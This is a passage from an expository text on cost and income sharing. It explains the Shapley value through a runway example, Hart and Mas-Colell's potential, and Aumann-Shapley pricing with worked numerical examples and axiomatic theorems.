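Next, suppose that C needed a runway costing only 12. B's contributions would not change, because C's runway would still be long enough for B. A would still pay 2, and B and C, now identical, would split the remaining 10. B would therefore pay 5, and must also pay 5 in the actual case. By exhaustion, C pays the remaining 11, and we reach this division without adding two games together.

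The general proof works in the same way, by induction on the number of groups with a nonzero dividend. If a player is outside at least one of these groups, removing that group's dividend leaves the player's contributions unchanged and produces a simpler game, in which the player's share is already known to be the Shapley value. Players who belong to all of the groups make identical contributions, so they share the remainder equally.

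This is the strongest reason to call the Shapley value a marginal-productivity rule. Any other rule that divides the total exactly and treats identical players alike must sometimes change a player's share even though the player's contributions have stayed the same. For example, under an equal split, A would pay 2 if everyone needed the short runway but pays 6 when C needs the long one. The nucleolus raises A's charge from 2 to 3 for the same change.

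The published version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young 1985), states a stronger requirement, that a player's share must not fall if the player's contributions to all coalitions rise or stay the same. For this reason, the paper recommends the Shapley value for cost allocation problems in which the underlying game changes. A rule without this property could give a department less of the gains after the department had become more useful to every group.

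The theorem uses a broader idea of productivity than Wicksteed's, because a Shapley share depends on what a player would add to every coalition, including those that never form.

It also relies heavily on symmetry. Without symmetry, charging the airlines in a fixed order would also qualify, since it exhausts the total and depends only on each airline's own contributions. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that Young's proof uses symmetry in an essential way and suggests studying rules without it, such as weighted Shapley values. Unequal weights are sometimes reasonable, as with the ranchers Thomson mentions, who use the same length of ditch to irrigate different areas of land. If C had twice the weight of each of the other airlines on every stretch of runway, the charges would be 1.5, 3.5 and 13.

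### The potential

The airlines' marginal contributions to the full cost were 0, 0 and 6. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, kept the idea of charging marginal contributions but computed them from a different number. They assigned each game a single number P, called the potential, and required the marginal contributions to P to add up to the total:

Σ [P(N) − P(N without i)] = v(N),

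where N is the grand coalition, the sum runs over its players, and the same equation must hold for every smaller coalition. With the potential of the empty group set to zero, only one function satisfies this requirement. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, rearranges it into a rule for computing the potential one size of group at a time:

P(N) = [v(N) + Σ P(N without i)] / n.

For a single airline, the potential equals the cost. For A and B, it is (12 + 6 + 12)/2 = 15.

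| Group | Cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 18 |
| A and B | 12 | 15 |
| A and C | 18 | 21 |
| B and C | 18 | 24 |
| A, B and C | 18 | 26 |

Removing A lowers the potential from 26 to 24, removing B lowers it to 21, and removing C lowers it to 15. The differences from 26 are 2, 5 and 11, which are the Shapley charges.

They agree in every game because the potential equals the sum of all Harsanyi dividends, each divided by the number of players in its group. Removing a player removes the terms for that player's groups, and those terms are exactly the player's Shapley value. (For divisible inputs, a similar function has marginal products that add up to the total.)

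The potential of 26 is also an expected cost. According to *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities*, Casajus showed in 2014 that the potential is the expected total worth of the groups that form when players arrive one by one and each is equally likely to start a new group or to join the group of any one of the players already there. In the runway example, all three airlines share one runway with probability 1/3, at a cost of 18. The other four arrangements have probability 1/6 each, and their costs are 36 with three separate runways and 30, 30 and 24 when two airlines share. The expected cost is therefore 26, and without A it would be 24.

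Since every charge comes from the same function, any two players affect each other's charges by the same amount. If C left, A's charge would rise by 1, from 2 to 3, and B's by 4, from 5 to 9. If A left, C's charge would also rise by 1, from 11 to 12, and if B left, it would rise by 4, from 11 to 15. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that this property, together with exhaustion, also determines the Shapley value. The property gives a reason, beyond neat algebra, to want charges to come from a potential.

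Hart and Mas-Colell also used the potential to show that the Shapley value has a form of consistency. Suppose the airlines agree that C will pay its Shapley charge in whatever group forms, and that A and B will divide the rest. A would pay 3 if it were alone with C, and B would pay 6. If all three join, A and B pay 7 between them, which is 2 less than the sum of those charges. Sharing this saving equally gives A a charge of 2 and B a charge of 5, as before.

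### Whether shares should be additive

A critic of additivity can argue that players judge a deal as a whole. Under the Shapley charges, A saves 4 compared with building its own runway, while B and C together save only 2 by including A. Under the nucleolus, A pays 3, so A saves 3 and B and C together also save 3. If the airlines applied the nucleolus to each stretch of runway separately, A would pay only 2. Someone who wants to balance the savings on the whole project has no obvious reason to accept the sum of three separate settlements.

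One reply is that additivity keeps the charges from depending on bookkeeping. Under the nucleolus, A would pay 3 if the airport billed the runway as one project and 2 if it billed the same runway as three. The condition is also less demanding than it may look, because it applies only when the worths add. If two projects make each other cheaper, the combined game is not the sum of the separate ones.

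Hart offers another reading, using averages instead of sums. If the players will take part in one of two equally likely games, each player can expect beforehand the average of their values in the two. This is persuasive when the value measures a player's prospects and the player does not mind risk. It is less persuasive when the players want a fair settlement of a game they already know.

In *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, Dubey (2018) tries to make the rule obvious without axioms about games. Any game can be written as a set of facilities, each with a cost or benefit that doesn't depend on how many of its assigned users turn up. Splitting each amount equally among those users gives the Shapley value. Dubey reports that high school students, fashion designers, actors and politicians all proposed this split without knowing any game theory.

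The runway fits this description well, with its three stretches as the facilities. The two partners who earn 100 together and nothing apart fit it less well. Each would need a private facility that brings in 100, and both would need to use a shared one that costs 100. Splitting that cost equally still leaves each partner with 50, but the facilities are made up. Dubey's method also treats each facility separately, which is close to assuming additivity, so a supporter of the nucleolus would probably reject it too.

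Some critics object more to the range of games that the axioms cover, since a condition on every possible game seems a lot to accept just to divide the cost of one runway. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that to single out the Shapley value, the axioms need to hold only for games formed by adding and subtracting subgames of the game in question. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* shows that properties stated only for runway problems also single it out.

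Young's theorem implies that anyone who keeps exhaustion and symmetry but rejects the Shapley value must let a player's share depend on something besides the player's own contributions. The nucleolus does this, and its supporters can argue that what other coalitions could achieve without a player is also relevant to a fair deal.

### Whether the orders matter

The airport builds the runway once, for all three airlines, so the arrivals used to calculate their charges are imaginary. Shapley presented the random orders in 1967 as "a convenient form for calculation", and the value can be defined without them, through the axioms or the potential. Those approaches still use the worths of coalitions that never form, so someone has to estimate what a runway for A and B alone would cost. An engineer can probably do that, but it may be much harder to estimate what a company would earn without its founder.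 The core and the nucleolus require the same estimates.

The objection is more serious when the airlines actually arrive in a particular order. Suppose A and B have built a runway for 12, with A paying 3 and B paying 9, and C then arrives and needs an extension costing 6. Under the Shapley value, C pays 11, of which 6 covers the extension, 1 goes back to A and 4 goes back to B. If the airlines think early users should bear the original cost, they will charge C only 6. They would be rejecting symmetry, because their rule treats airlines differently according to when they arrived.

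Bargaining can also lead to the Shapley value without any random order. Casajus and Huettner cite a procedure by Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2001) in which players bid for the right to propose a division. Suppose the two partners each offer to pay the other for this right. The winner can propose to keep all 100, because the other partner would get nothing by refusing. If both bid 50, the winner pays the loser 50 and each ends up with 50, so neither gains by changing the bid. The result supports using the Shapley value to predict how people divide gains when they bargain under these rules, though other rules can lead to a different division.

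### Shares outside the core

The Shapley value can give a coalition less than it could obtain alone. For example, the landlord and two peasants produce a crop worth 95 with one peasant working and 100 with both. The value gives the landlord 65 and each peasant 17.5, so the landlord and one peasant receive 82.5 together, although they could produce 95 without the other peasant. The landlord could dismiss one peasant, pay the other 20 and keep 75. In the core, neither peasant gets more than 5.

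This cannot happen on the runway, where an airline never adds more to the cost of a larger group than to that of a smaller group inside it. Game theorists call such cost games concave. In any order of joining, each member of a coalition S pays the cost of being added to everyone who came before, which is at most the cost of being added only to the earlier arrivals in S. These upper limits add up to the cost of serving S alone, so S never pays more than that. This holds in every order, so it also holds on average. For gains, the corresponding condition is that a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. The second peasant fails this condition by adding 5 to a landlord who already has a worker but 95 to one who has none.

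Even where the core is not empty, a division outside it may reflect potential alliances that the core leaves out. The two peasants, for instance, could bargain as one party and become as indispensable as the landlord. Shapley argued, about traders in a glove market, that the value measures the potential for such alliances without describing how they would form. People could dispute whether the peasants deserve credit for an alliance they have not made, and a landlord who is free to dismiss one of them is unlikely to give them that credit.

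Where groups can leave, a division outside the core may not last. Thomson points out that groups cannot always leave, but that comparing a group's share with what it could get alone still shows whether one group subsidizes another. However, with five or more players, any rule that chooses from the core whenever it is not empty must sometimes lower a player's share when a coalition containing that player becomes more productive and nothing else changes. The Shapley value never does this, because such a change can only raise the marginal contributions of the coalition's members.

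## Averaging marginal products as production grows from zero

Calculating a Shapley value requires a list of players. When airlines share the cost of a runway, the players are the airlines, but a firm that makes large amounts of several divisible goods has only a list of quantities. The Shapley-Shubik rule treats the whole quantity of each good as one player, so it depends only on the costs of making all or none of each good, not on the cost of making part of each. The Aumann-Shapley value instead treats every tiny unit of every good as a player.

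Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. "Non-atomic" means that no single player is big enough to affect the total noticeably. Applied to costs, the theory sets each good's unit price equal to its marginal cost, averaged as production grows from zero in fixed proportions.

### Why production grows in fixed proportions

In *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) picture the goods as types of corn piled into one heap, with every bit of the heap a player. Suppose the heap contains 10,000 grains of white corn and 20,000 of yellow, and the grains join one at a time in random order. When half have joined, about 5,000 of those should be white, and in 95 percent of orders the number is between 4,920 and 5,080. With 100 times as many grains, the percentage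 error would be about a tenth as large.

The grains already present are thus almost always mixed in about the same proportions as the whole heap. A group with all of the white corn and none of the yellow, which the Shapley-Shubik rule relies on, practically never occurs.

Each grain is also equally likely to arrive at any point in the order. *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* (Mertens, 1988) describes a player's arrival time t as "uniformly distributed" between 0 and 1, and the players who came earlier as an almost perfect sample of size t.

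This leads directly to the price. Let x be the list of actual quantities, C the cost function and Cᵢ the marginal cost of good i. If a small amount ε of good i arrives when a fraction t of everything is present, it adds about ε · Cᵢ(tx) to the cost. Averaging over all values of t and dividing by ε gives the price per unit:

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ Cᵢ(tx) dt.

The same formula applies to a production function, with marginal products in place of marginal costs. For example, suppose x units of one input and y units of another produce 60x²y units of output. With one unit of each, output is 60. The table shows the Shapley value when we cut each input into equal pieces and treat every piece as a player.

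| Pieces per input | First input's share | Second input's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 |
| 10 | 39 | 21 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 20.1 |

The shares approach 40 and 20. The formula gives the same result, since the marginal products at scale t are 120t² and 60t², which average 40 and 20. According to Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, the shares approach the formula's result for every function with continuous derivatives, as long as every player becomes small. Working with limits also avoids applying the random-order definition to a continuum of players, since Aumann and Shapley proved that it does not carry over directly.

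### Exhaustion

As t rises, total cost C(tx) rises at the rate

x₁C₁(tx) + … + xₙCₙ(tx).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives C(x) − C(0). Integrating the terms separately gives x₁p₁ + … + xₙpₙ, the revenue from selling x at these prices. If C(0) = 0, revenue equals total cost, whether or not C is homogeneous.

Suppose the cost function is C(x, y) = (x + y)² + 4y and output is 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second. The marginal costs are 2(x + y) and 2(x + y) + 4. At scale t the quantities are t and 2t, so the marginal costs are 6t and 6t + 4.

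| Scale | Quantities | Total cost | Marginal cost of first good | Marginal cost of second good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 | 6.25 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 17 | 6 | 10 |

The average marginal costs are 3 and 7. Charging these as prices raises 3 from the first good and 14 from the second, which together equal the total cost of 17. Charging the marginal costs at full scale, 6 and 10, would raise 26.

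Charging marginal costs along any path from zero to the actual quantities recovers the full 17, so exhaustion alone does not justify the straight line. If the firm made all of the first good and then all of the second, the charges would be 1 and 16. In the opposite order they would be 5 and 12. The accounting scholar A. L. Thomas objected in 1974 that nothing determines which path to use. The random-order argument gives a reason to use the straight line, provided one is willing to treat all units alike.

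Using the straight line also reduces the information needed to calculate prices. Neyman describes a "diagonal property", which for costs means that two cost functions that agree near the line give the same prices. A firm that always makes its goods in about the same proportions may have good cost estimates near the line and very poor ones elsewhere. But the prices ignore any savings from specializing in one good.

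### Two products and a fast machine

In Young's edited volume *Cost Allocation* (1985), Mirman, Tauman and Zang use a small factory to compare the rules. It makes 40 units of product A and 200 units of product B, and has one fast machine and two slow ones. On the fast machine, a unit of A takes 1 minute and costs $1, and a unit of B takes 2 minutes and costs $3. On a slow machine, a unit of A costs $10 and a unit of B costs $25. The fast machine runs for 400 minutes a day, which is just enough time to make all 200 units of B. The cheapest plan is to make all of B on the fast machine and all of A on the slow ones, for a total of $1,000.

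Charging each product for the machine it uses would make A cost $10 a unit and B $3. This seems wrong, because A is cheaper to make on either kind of machine. The factory makes A on the slow machines only because moving B there would cost even more.

As production grows from zero, the fast machine can handle everything until output reaches 10/11 of full scale, and the marginal costs are $1 for A and $3 for B. Beyond that point, another unit of A costs $10 because it has to be made on a slow machine. Another unit of B still costs $3 to make, but it also moves two units of A to the slow machines at an extra $9 each, so its marginal cost is $21. The Aumann-Shapley price of A is therefore 10/11 of $1 plus 1/11 of $10, or about $1.82, and the same weights give B a price of about $4.64.

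| Rule | Price of A | Price of B | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on the machine used | $10.00 | $3.00 | $1,000 |
| Marginal cost at full scale | $10.00 | $21.00 | $4,600 |
| Shapley-Shubik | $5.50 | $3.90 | $1,000 |
| Aumann-Shapley | $1.82 | $4.64 | $1,000 |

The factory could make A by itself for $40 and B by itself for $600, so competition for the fast machine accounts for the other $360. Charging by machine assigns all of this to A, and the Shapley-Shubik rule splits it equally. The Aumann-Shapley value charges about $33 of it to A and $327 to B, the same 1 to 10 ratio as the fast-machine time the two products would need (40 minutes and 400 minutes).

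That makes the Aumann-Shapley prices attractive to someone who wants to know how much each product contributes to the congestion. They are a poor guide to some other questions, such as how much the factory would save by dropping A. It would save $400, although A's share is only about $73. Mirman, Tauman and Zang recommend using marginal values to choose what to produce.

### The pricing axioms

Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), and Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* (1982), independently derived the rule from conditions on prices, without imagining units as players. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, start from four such conditions:

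- Rescaling: a change in the unit of measurement changes the price to match, so a price per ton is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.
- Consistency: if goods are interchangeable, each has the price that a single good would have if the firm made their combined quantity. For example, red cars and blue cars that cost the same to make have the same price.
- Additivity: if a cost is the sum of two costs, such as labor and materials, each price is the sum of the prices for the two.
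- Positivity: if making more never lowers the cost at any quantities up to the actual ones, no price is negative.

(This consistency condition is unrelated to the one Hart and Mas-Colell used for games.)

Adding exhaustion as a fifth condition determines the prices in the example. The cost (x + y)² + 4y has two parts. In the first part the goods are interchangeable, so they are priced as a single good. The firm makes 3 units of it for 9, so the price is 3 per unit. The second part depends only on the second good, so it adds 4 to that good's price. It adds nothing to the first good's price, because *Cost sharing* shows that rescaling and consistency together imply a price of zero for any good that doesn't affect the cost. So the prices are 3 and 7.

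Mirman, Tauman and Zang use the axioms to argue that Aumann-Shapley prices extend the idea of average cost to several goods. When a firm makes only one good, its average cost satisfies the axioms of rescaling, additivity, positivity and exhaustion. Consistency then links problems with several goods to problems with one. If the goods have separate costs, the Aumann-Shapley price of each good is its average cost.

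### Samet and Tauman's three theorems

Samet and Tauman's Theorem A describes every rule that meets the four conditions, whether or not it recovers the total cost. Each of these rules sets a price equal to a weighted sum of the good's marginal costs along the straight line from zero to the actual quantities. The weights cannot be negative, and they are the same for every good and every cost function. In symbols,

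pᵢ = ∫ Cᵢ(tx) dμ(t),

where μ is a measure that describes how much weight falls on each part of the line. The table applies four choices of weights to the cost function (x + y)² + 4y at (1, 2).

| Weights | First price | Second price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at zero | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Spread evenly | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Half spread evenly, half at full scale | 4.5 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| All at full scale | 6 | 10 | 26 |

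Weighting marginal costs evenly as production grows from zero to full scale gives the Aumann-Shapley prices, and putting all the weight on full scale gives marginal cost prices. The weights do not have to add up to one, so setting prices at twice marginal cost also qualifies.

The proof begins with a single good. Additivity and positivity imply that its price is a weighted sum of its marginal costs at quantities from zero to the actual amount. This step uses the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about functions whose inputs are functions. Consistency and rescaling extend the result to costs that depend on one weighted total of several goods, such as (2x + 3y)². Additivity then extends it to every polynomial that equals zero when nothing is produced, because each is a combination of powers of such totals. Finally, polynomials can approximate any cost function with continuous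 derivatives closely enough that the result holds for those functions too.

The function xy illustrates the polynomial step. Since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, the prices for 2xy equal those for (x + y)² minus those for x² and y². If the prices also recover total cost, then at (3, 4) each good in (x + y)² has a price of 7. Subtracting the first good's price of 3 for x² and the second good's price of 4 for y² leaves prices of 4 and 3 for 2xy, or 2 and 1.5 for xy. Multiplying by the quantities gives shares of 6 and 6, as in the earlier comparison of the three rules.

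This also explains why the axioms lead to a straight line. Along that line, all totals reach any given fraction of their final values at the same time, even though they weight the goods differently.

Theorem B uses a stronger positivity condition, which requires a price to be nonnegative whenever making more does not lower the cost near the actual quantities, even if it would have lowered the cost at a smaller scale. The only rules left are those that set prices equal to marginal cost at the actual quantities, multiplied by a constant. The constant must be one if we also require that a good that always costs 1 per unit has a price of 1.

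To see why, suppose a firm makes 100 units of a good. The first 50 cost 1 each and the rest are free. Total cost is flat near 100 units, so the stronger condition rules out a negative price. The negative of this cost function is also flat there, so its price can't be negative either. By additivity, the two prices are opposites, so both must be zero. Samet and Tauman repeat this argument with flat sections that begin closer and closer to full scale, and conclude that no weight can fall below full scale. The Aumann-Shapley price in this example is 0.50, which recovers the 50 that the firm spent.

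Theorem C keeps the original positivity condition and adds exhaustion, which leaves only the Aumann-Shapley prices. With one good, total cost is the sum of the marginal costs of all units, weighted equally. No other weights recover the total for every cost function, and Theorem A requires the same weights when there are several goods. This gives a short new proof of the results by Billera and Heath and by Mirman and Tauman.

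The theorems narrow the dispute between supporters of marginal-cost pricing and supporters of Aumann-Shapley pricing to whether costs at smaller scales of production should affect a price. Both rules satisfy the same four basic conditions, so each rule prices interchangeable goods equally, and its prices don't depend on units of measurement. Costs at smaller scales are irrelevant to deciding whether to make one more unit, but they are part of the total that someone has to pay.

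Additivity is open to some of the same objections as in the Shapley value, but Samet and Tauman show that two other conditions can replace it. The first requires the price of a bundle containing one unit of each of two goods to be the sum of their prices. The second requires that if a firm makes cars and shoes independently, the price of shoes depends only on the cost of making shoes. Additivity follows if each good is treated as a bundle of two parts, one that needs only labor and one that needs only materials. By the second condition, the price of each part depends only on its own cost function, and by the first, the price of the good is the sum of the prices of its parts.

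A critic of additivity must therefore reject one of these two conditions. The second is hard to reject for cars and shoes, but easier to reject for imaginary parts that no firm could make separately. *Cost Allocation with Variable Production and the Shapley Value* (2019), a review of such rules, finds that their characterizations mostly rest on either additivity or monotonicity, which requires a lower cost share when marginal cost falls. Young's 1985 characterization of Aumann-Shapley prices uses monotonicity.

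### Divisible goods and given quantities

The formula assumes finely divisible goods. When goods come in whole units, each unit can be a player in an ordinary Shapley value. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* shows that this version is the only additive rule that charges nothing for demands that do not affect cost and never lets buyers gain by merging or splitting their demands.

The axioms also take the quantities as given, although buyers facing prices of 3 and 7 might not want exactly 1 and 2 units. Mirman and Tauman showed that, for a general class of cost functions, some set of quantities yields Aumann-Shapley prices at which buyers would choose those same quantities. A regulator could therefore use the rule to set prices that cover costs and match demand.

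### Cost functions with kinks

The original theorems require continuous derivatives, but many real cost functions have kinks. For example, the factory's marginal costs jump when the fast machine reaches capacity. The formula still works because the line crosses the kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the average. Samet and colleagues proved that Aumann-Shapley prices are still the only prices that satisfy the axioms for a class of functions with such kinks, including the cost of shipping a good from several depots to several destinations.

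The formula fails when the line runs along a kink. This happens in Pareto's case of fixed proportions, where each unit of output needs one unit of labor and one of capital. With 16 units of each, the two inputs stay equal from zero to full scale, so neither has a well-defined marginal product at any point along the line.

Mertens solved this problem by using the fact that a random sample is never perfectly proportional. About half the time, labor is slightly scarcer than capital when a unit of labor arrives, so the new unit adds to output. The rest of the time it adds nothing. On average, each unit of labor or capital adds half a unit of output, so each input receives 8 of the 16 units.

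With three or more inputs, the result can depend on how the small imbalances are distributed. In finite samples they roughly follow a normal distribution, but its shape depends on how finely one divides each input, which should not affect the shares. Mertens proved that only one distribution avoids the problem. In *Cost sharing*, each good's imbalance follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, multiplied by the good's quantity. If two goods are combined, the sum of their imbalances has the same distribution as the imbalance of a single good with their total quantity, as consistency requires. The paper proves that this extension is the only rule that satisfies the five axioms (with a slightly different version of positivity) on piecewise linear functions, and also the only one that does so on convex cost functions whose marginal costs never fall as scale increases.

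The extended rule is still awkward because a small error in measuring the inputs could change the shares completely. If the firm in Pareto's example has 17 units of capital instead of 16, labor is the scarcer input everywhere along the line, so labor receives all 16 units of output and capital receives nothing.

### Fixed costs

The proof of exhaustion shows that the prices recover C(x) − C(0), so they do not cover any cost the firm would bear even if it produced nothing. On the imaginary telephone network, ten calls at the Aumann-Shapley price of 1 bring in 10, which leaves the set-up cost of 90 unpaid.

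No rule can solve this problem and keep all five axioms. Suppose five of the calls take place during the day and five in the evening. The calls are interchangeable, so consistency and exhaustion require a price of 10 for each. But a bookkeeper could split the total cost into two parts, one of 1 per daytime call and the other of 90 plus 1 per evening call. Additivity would then require a price of 1 for a daytime call and 19 for an evening call.

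Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, proposed two solutions. One is to use the long-run cost function, which gives the lowest cost of producing each combination of goods when the firm can choose any technology. This function often has no fixed cost, because a firm planning to produce very little would not buy expensive equipment.

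In an example from Young's volume, a firm makes 6 units of each of two goods. One technology has no fixed cost and costs 3 per unit of the first good and 2 per unit of the second. Another has a fixed cost of 9 and costs 1 per unit of either good. The second technology is cheaper at full scale, at 21 instead of 30, but the first is cheaper below half that scale. As output of both goods grows equally from zero, the long-run marginal costs are therefore 3 and 2 for the first half and 1 and 1 for the second half. The prices are the averages of these marginal costs, 2 and 1.5.

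After covering its own variable cost of 1, each unit of the first good contributes 1 to the fixed cost and each unit of the second contributes 0.5. Across all units, these contributions total 9. This division makes sense because the equipment saves 2 on each unit of the first good and only 1 on each unit of the second.

The other solution is for fixed costs that remain in the long run, or for firms that cannot switch to the best technology. The simplest ways to divide such a cost each break an axiom. An equal charge per unit depends on the units of measurement. An equal charge per good treats red and blue cars differently if the firm makes more of one color. Mirman and colleagues weakened additivity. If the variable cost is the sum of two parts, it must be possible to divide the fixed cost between them so that the prices for the two parts add up to the prices for the whole. The larger part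 must receive at least as much of the fixed cost as the smaller. The only rule that meets this condition and the other four axioms raises every Aumann-Shapley price by the same percentage.

Suppose, for example, the firm with variable cost (x + y)² + 4y also has a fixed cost of 8.5, half its variable cost of 17. The prices rise by half, from 3 and 7 to 4.5 and 10.5, and revenue is 25.5. On the telephone network, the price of a call rises from 1 to 10.

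This is a reasonable compromise when the firm must bear the fixed cost whatever it makes, but much less so when only one good needs the equipment. If the 8.5 were the cost of a machine used only for the first good, the rule would still charge 7 of it to the second.

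## When the three divisions agree

When output is zero without inputs, the Shapley-Shubik rule and the Aumann-Shapley value always divide exactly the total. Marginal-product shares always add up to the total only under constant returns to scale, so they can match either rule at all quantities only in that case. Constant returns are enough to make them equal the Aumann-Shapley shares, but not the Shapley-Shubik shares. For example, if output is x^(1/3) · y^(2/3), with x = 27 and y = 8, the marginal-product and Aumann-Shapley shares are both 4 and 8, while the Shapley-Shubik shares are 6 and 6.

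### A potential for divisible inputs

The airlines' Shapley charges were marginal contributions to a potential instead of to the cost itself. Hart (1994), in *Value Equivalence Theorems*, uses the same idea for divisible inputs. The potential is now a function P of the quantities, with P(0) = 0. If Pᵢ is the rate at which P rises with input i, then at every combination of inputs

x₁P₁(x) + … + xₙPₙ(x) = f(x).

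To find P, increase all inputs from zero in fixed proportions. As the scale t rises, P(tx) rises at the rate x₁P₁(tx) + … + xₙPₙ(tx). By the condition above, applied at the point tx, this rate equals f(tx)/t. Adding up the increases gives

P(x) = ∫₀¹ [f(tx)/t] dt.

A small rise in xᵢ increases f(tx) at the rate t · fᵢ(tx). The factor t cancels, so

Pᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ fᵢ(tx) dt,

which is the Aumann-Shapley price of input i. Hart and Monderer (1997), in *Potentials and Weighted Values of Non-Atomic Games*, prove that on suitable classes of differentiable games, there is only one way to assign potentials, and it generates the Aumann-Shapley value.

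For a polynomial, the integral that defines the potential divides each term by its degree. The cost (x + y)² + 4y therefore has the potential (x + y)²/2 + 4y, whose derivatives are x + y and x + y + 4. At (1, 2) these are 3 and 7, the prices found earlier by averaging. The function 60x²y has degree three, so its potential is 20x²y, with derivatives of 40 and 20 at (1, 1).

A potential also makes any two goods affect each other's prices equally, because both effects equal the same second derivative of P. In the cost example, one more unit of either good raises the price of the other by 1. The airlines affected each other's charges equally for a similar reason.

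### Constant returns

If f is homogeneous of degree one, then by Euler's theorem f itself meets the condition for a potential. So P = f, and the Aumann-Shapley prices are the marginal products. The averaging formula gives the same prices, because marginal products do not change with scale under constant returns.

Many small owners might hold each input and be free to form groups. In that case, the core gives the same answer if f is differentiable and groups never lose by combining. Suppose the prices pᵢ exhaust output and no group could produce more than it receives. Then for a group with quantities z,

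p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ ≥ f(z),

with equality when the group includes everyone. Under constant returns, doubling a group doubles both sides, so the inequality holds for every combination of inputs and not just for those smaller than x. The difference between the two sides is therefore smallest at x, where it is zero. Its slope must also be zero there, so each pᵢ equals the marginal product fᵢ(x).

Hart uses this argument to explain why the value and the core coincide in large competitive markets. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the core contains only the division into 4 and 8. Suppose the owners of each input instead received 6 in total. All the owners of the second input and half the owners of the first would together receive 9, but they could produce about 9.52 on their own.

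### Other degrees and proportional shares

If f is homogeneous of degree k > 0, its marginal products at scale t are t^(k−1) times those at full scale. The average of t^(k−1) over t from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so each Aumann-Shapley price is the marginal product divided by k. The table shows the effect on three Cobb-Douglas firms, each with 16 units of labor and 16 of capital, with labor's share listed first.

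| Production function | Degree | Output | Marginal-product shares | Aumann-Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L^(1/2) · K^(1/4) | 3/4 | 8 | 4 and 2 | 5.33 and 2.67 |
| L^(3/4) · K^(1/4) | 1 | 16 | 12 and 4 | 12 and 4 |
| L^(3/4) · K^(1/2) | 5/4 | 32 | 24 and 16 | 19.2 and 12.8 |

The ratio of labor's share to capital's is the same under both rules in every row. The same is true of every rule in Samet and Tauman's family, which sets prices at a weighted sum of marginal costs along the straight line from zero. For a cost function of degree k, the price of good i under such a rule is

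pᵢ = Cᵢ(x) · ∫ t^(k−1) dμ(t).

The integral is the same for every good, so changing the weights μ raises or lowers all prices in the same proportion. If k is above one and all the weight is at zero, every price is zero. People who disagree about how much costs at smaller scales should count therefore disagree only about how much revenue to raise.

This proportionality holds for some functions that are not homogeneous of any degree. Suppose output is G(g(x)), where g is homogeneous of degree one and G is increasing. Economists call such a function homothetic. At scale t, the marginal product of input i is G′(t · g(x)) · gᵢ(x). The first factor is the same for every input, so averaging over t leaves the ratios of the marginal products unchanged.

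The firm used to illustrate Wicksell's argument is of this kind, since its output depends only on L^(3/4) · K^(1/4). With 8 units of each input, its marginal-product shares are 7.68 and 2.56, but its output is 6.4. The Aumann-Shapley value keeps the ratio of three to one and gives 4.8 and 1.6. Partners who own such a technology could therefore calculate marginal-product shares and reduce them all by the same percentage.

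No other increasing production functions allow this at all quantities. If the Aumann-Shapley prices are always proportional to the marginal products, then any small change in the inputs that leaves f unchanged also leaves P unchanged. P is therefore a function of output alone, say φ(f), and the condition for a potential becomes

φ′(f) · [x₁f₁(x) + … + xₙfₙ(x)] = f(x).

This makes the sum of the marginal-product shares depend only on output, so the scale elasticity is the same for every combination of inputs that produces the same amount. The function must therefore be homothetic.

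In *On consistency of income and cost sharing*, Forgó and Szidarovszky (1999) derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the Aumann-Shapley shares to match those of a modified marginal rule, when raising any contributor's performance can always raise income. They also prove an impossibility theorem for income functions with an isolated maximum. If the function is smooth at that maximum and all contributions there are positive, every marginal product is zero, so no scaling of the marginal-product shares can divide the income.

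### Exhaustion at a single scale

Marginal-product shares can add up to the total at one point without matching the Aumann-Shapley shares there. Let output be x² + 2√y, with one unit of each input. Output is 3, and the marginal products are 2 and 1, so the marginal-product shares add up to 3.

At scale t, the marginal products are 2t and 1/√t. Their averages, 1 and 2, are the Aumann-Shapley shares. These are also the amounts that each input produces by itself, since neither affects what the other adds, so the Shapley-Shubik rule gives the same shares.

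The first input's marginal product rises with scale, so paying every unit at the final rate overpays that input by 1. The second input's marginal product falls, so the same rule underpays it by 1. These errors cancel only by coincidence. With 4 units of each input, output is 20, but the marginal-product shares are 32 and 2, which add up to 34. The Aumann-Shapley shares are 16 and 4, which add up to the output.

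If production is homothetic, the marginal-product shares are proportional to the Aumann-Shapley shares. The two are therefore equal at any scale where the marginal-product shares add up to total output, even if they don't add up to it at other scales. In Wicksell's case, both sets of shares are 12 and 4 at the efficient scale of 16 units.

Competition does not guarantee that the divisions agree. It pushes firms toward a scale at which marginal payments exhaust revenue, and those payments depend only on marginal products at that scale. The Aumann-Shapley shares also depend on marginal products at smaller scales. If labor's marginal product in a small plant turned out to be higher than anyone had believed, labor's Aumann-Shapley share would rise, but its competitive wage would stay the same.

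### One owner for each input

Suppose there are two inputs, each with one owner. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives the first owner the average of what the input adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

½ · f(x, 0) + ½ · [f(x, y) − f(0, y)].

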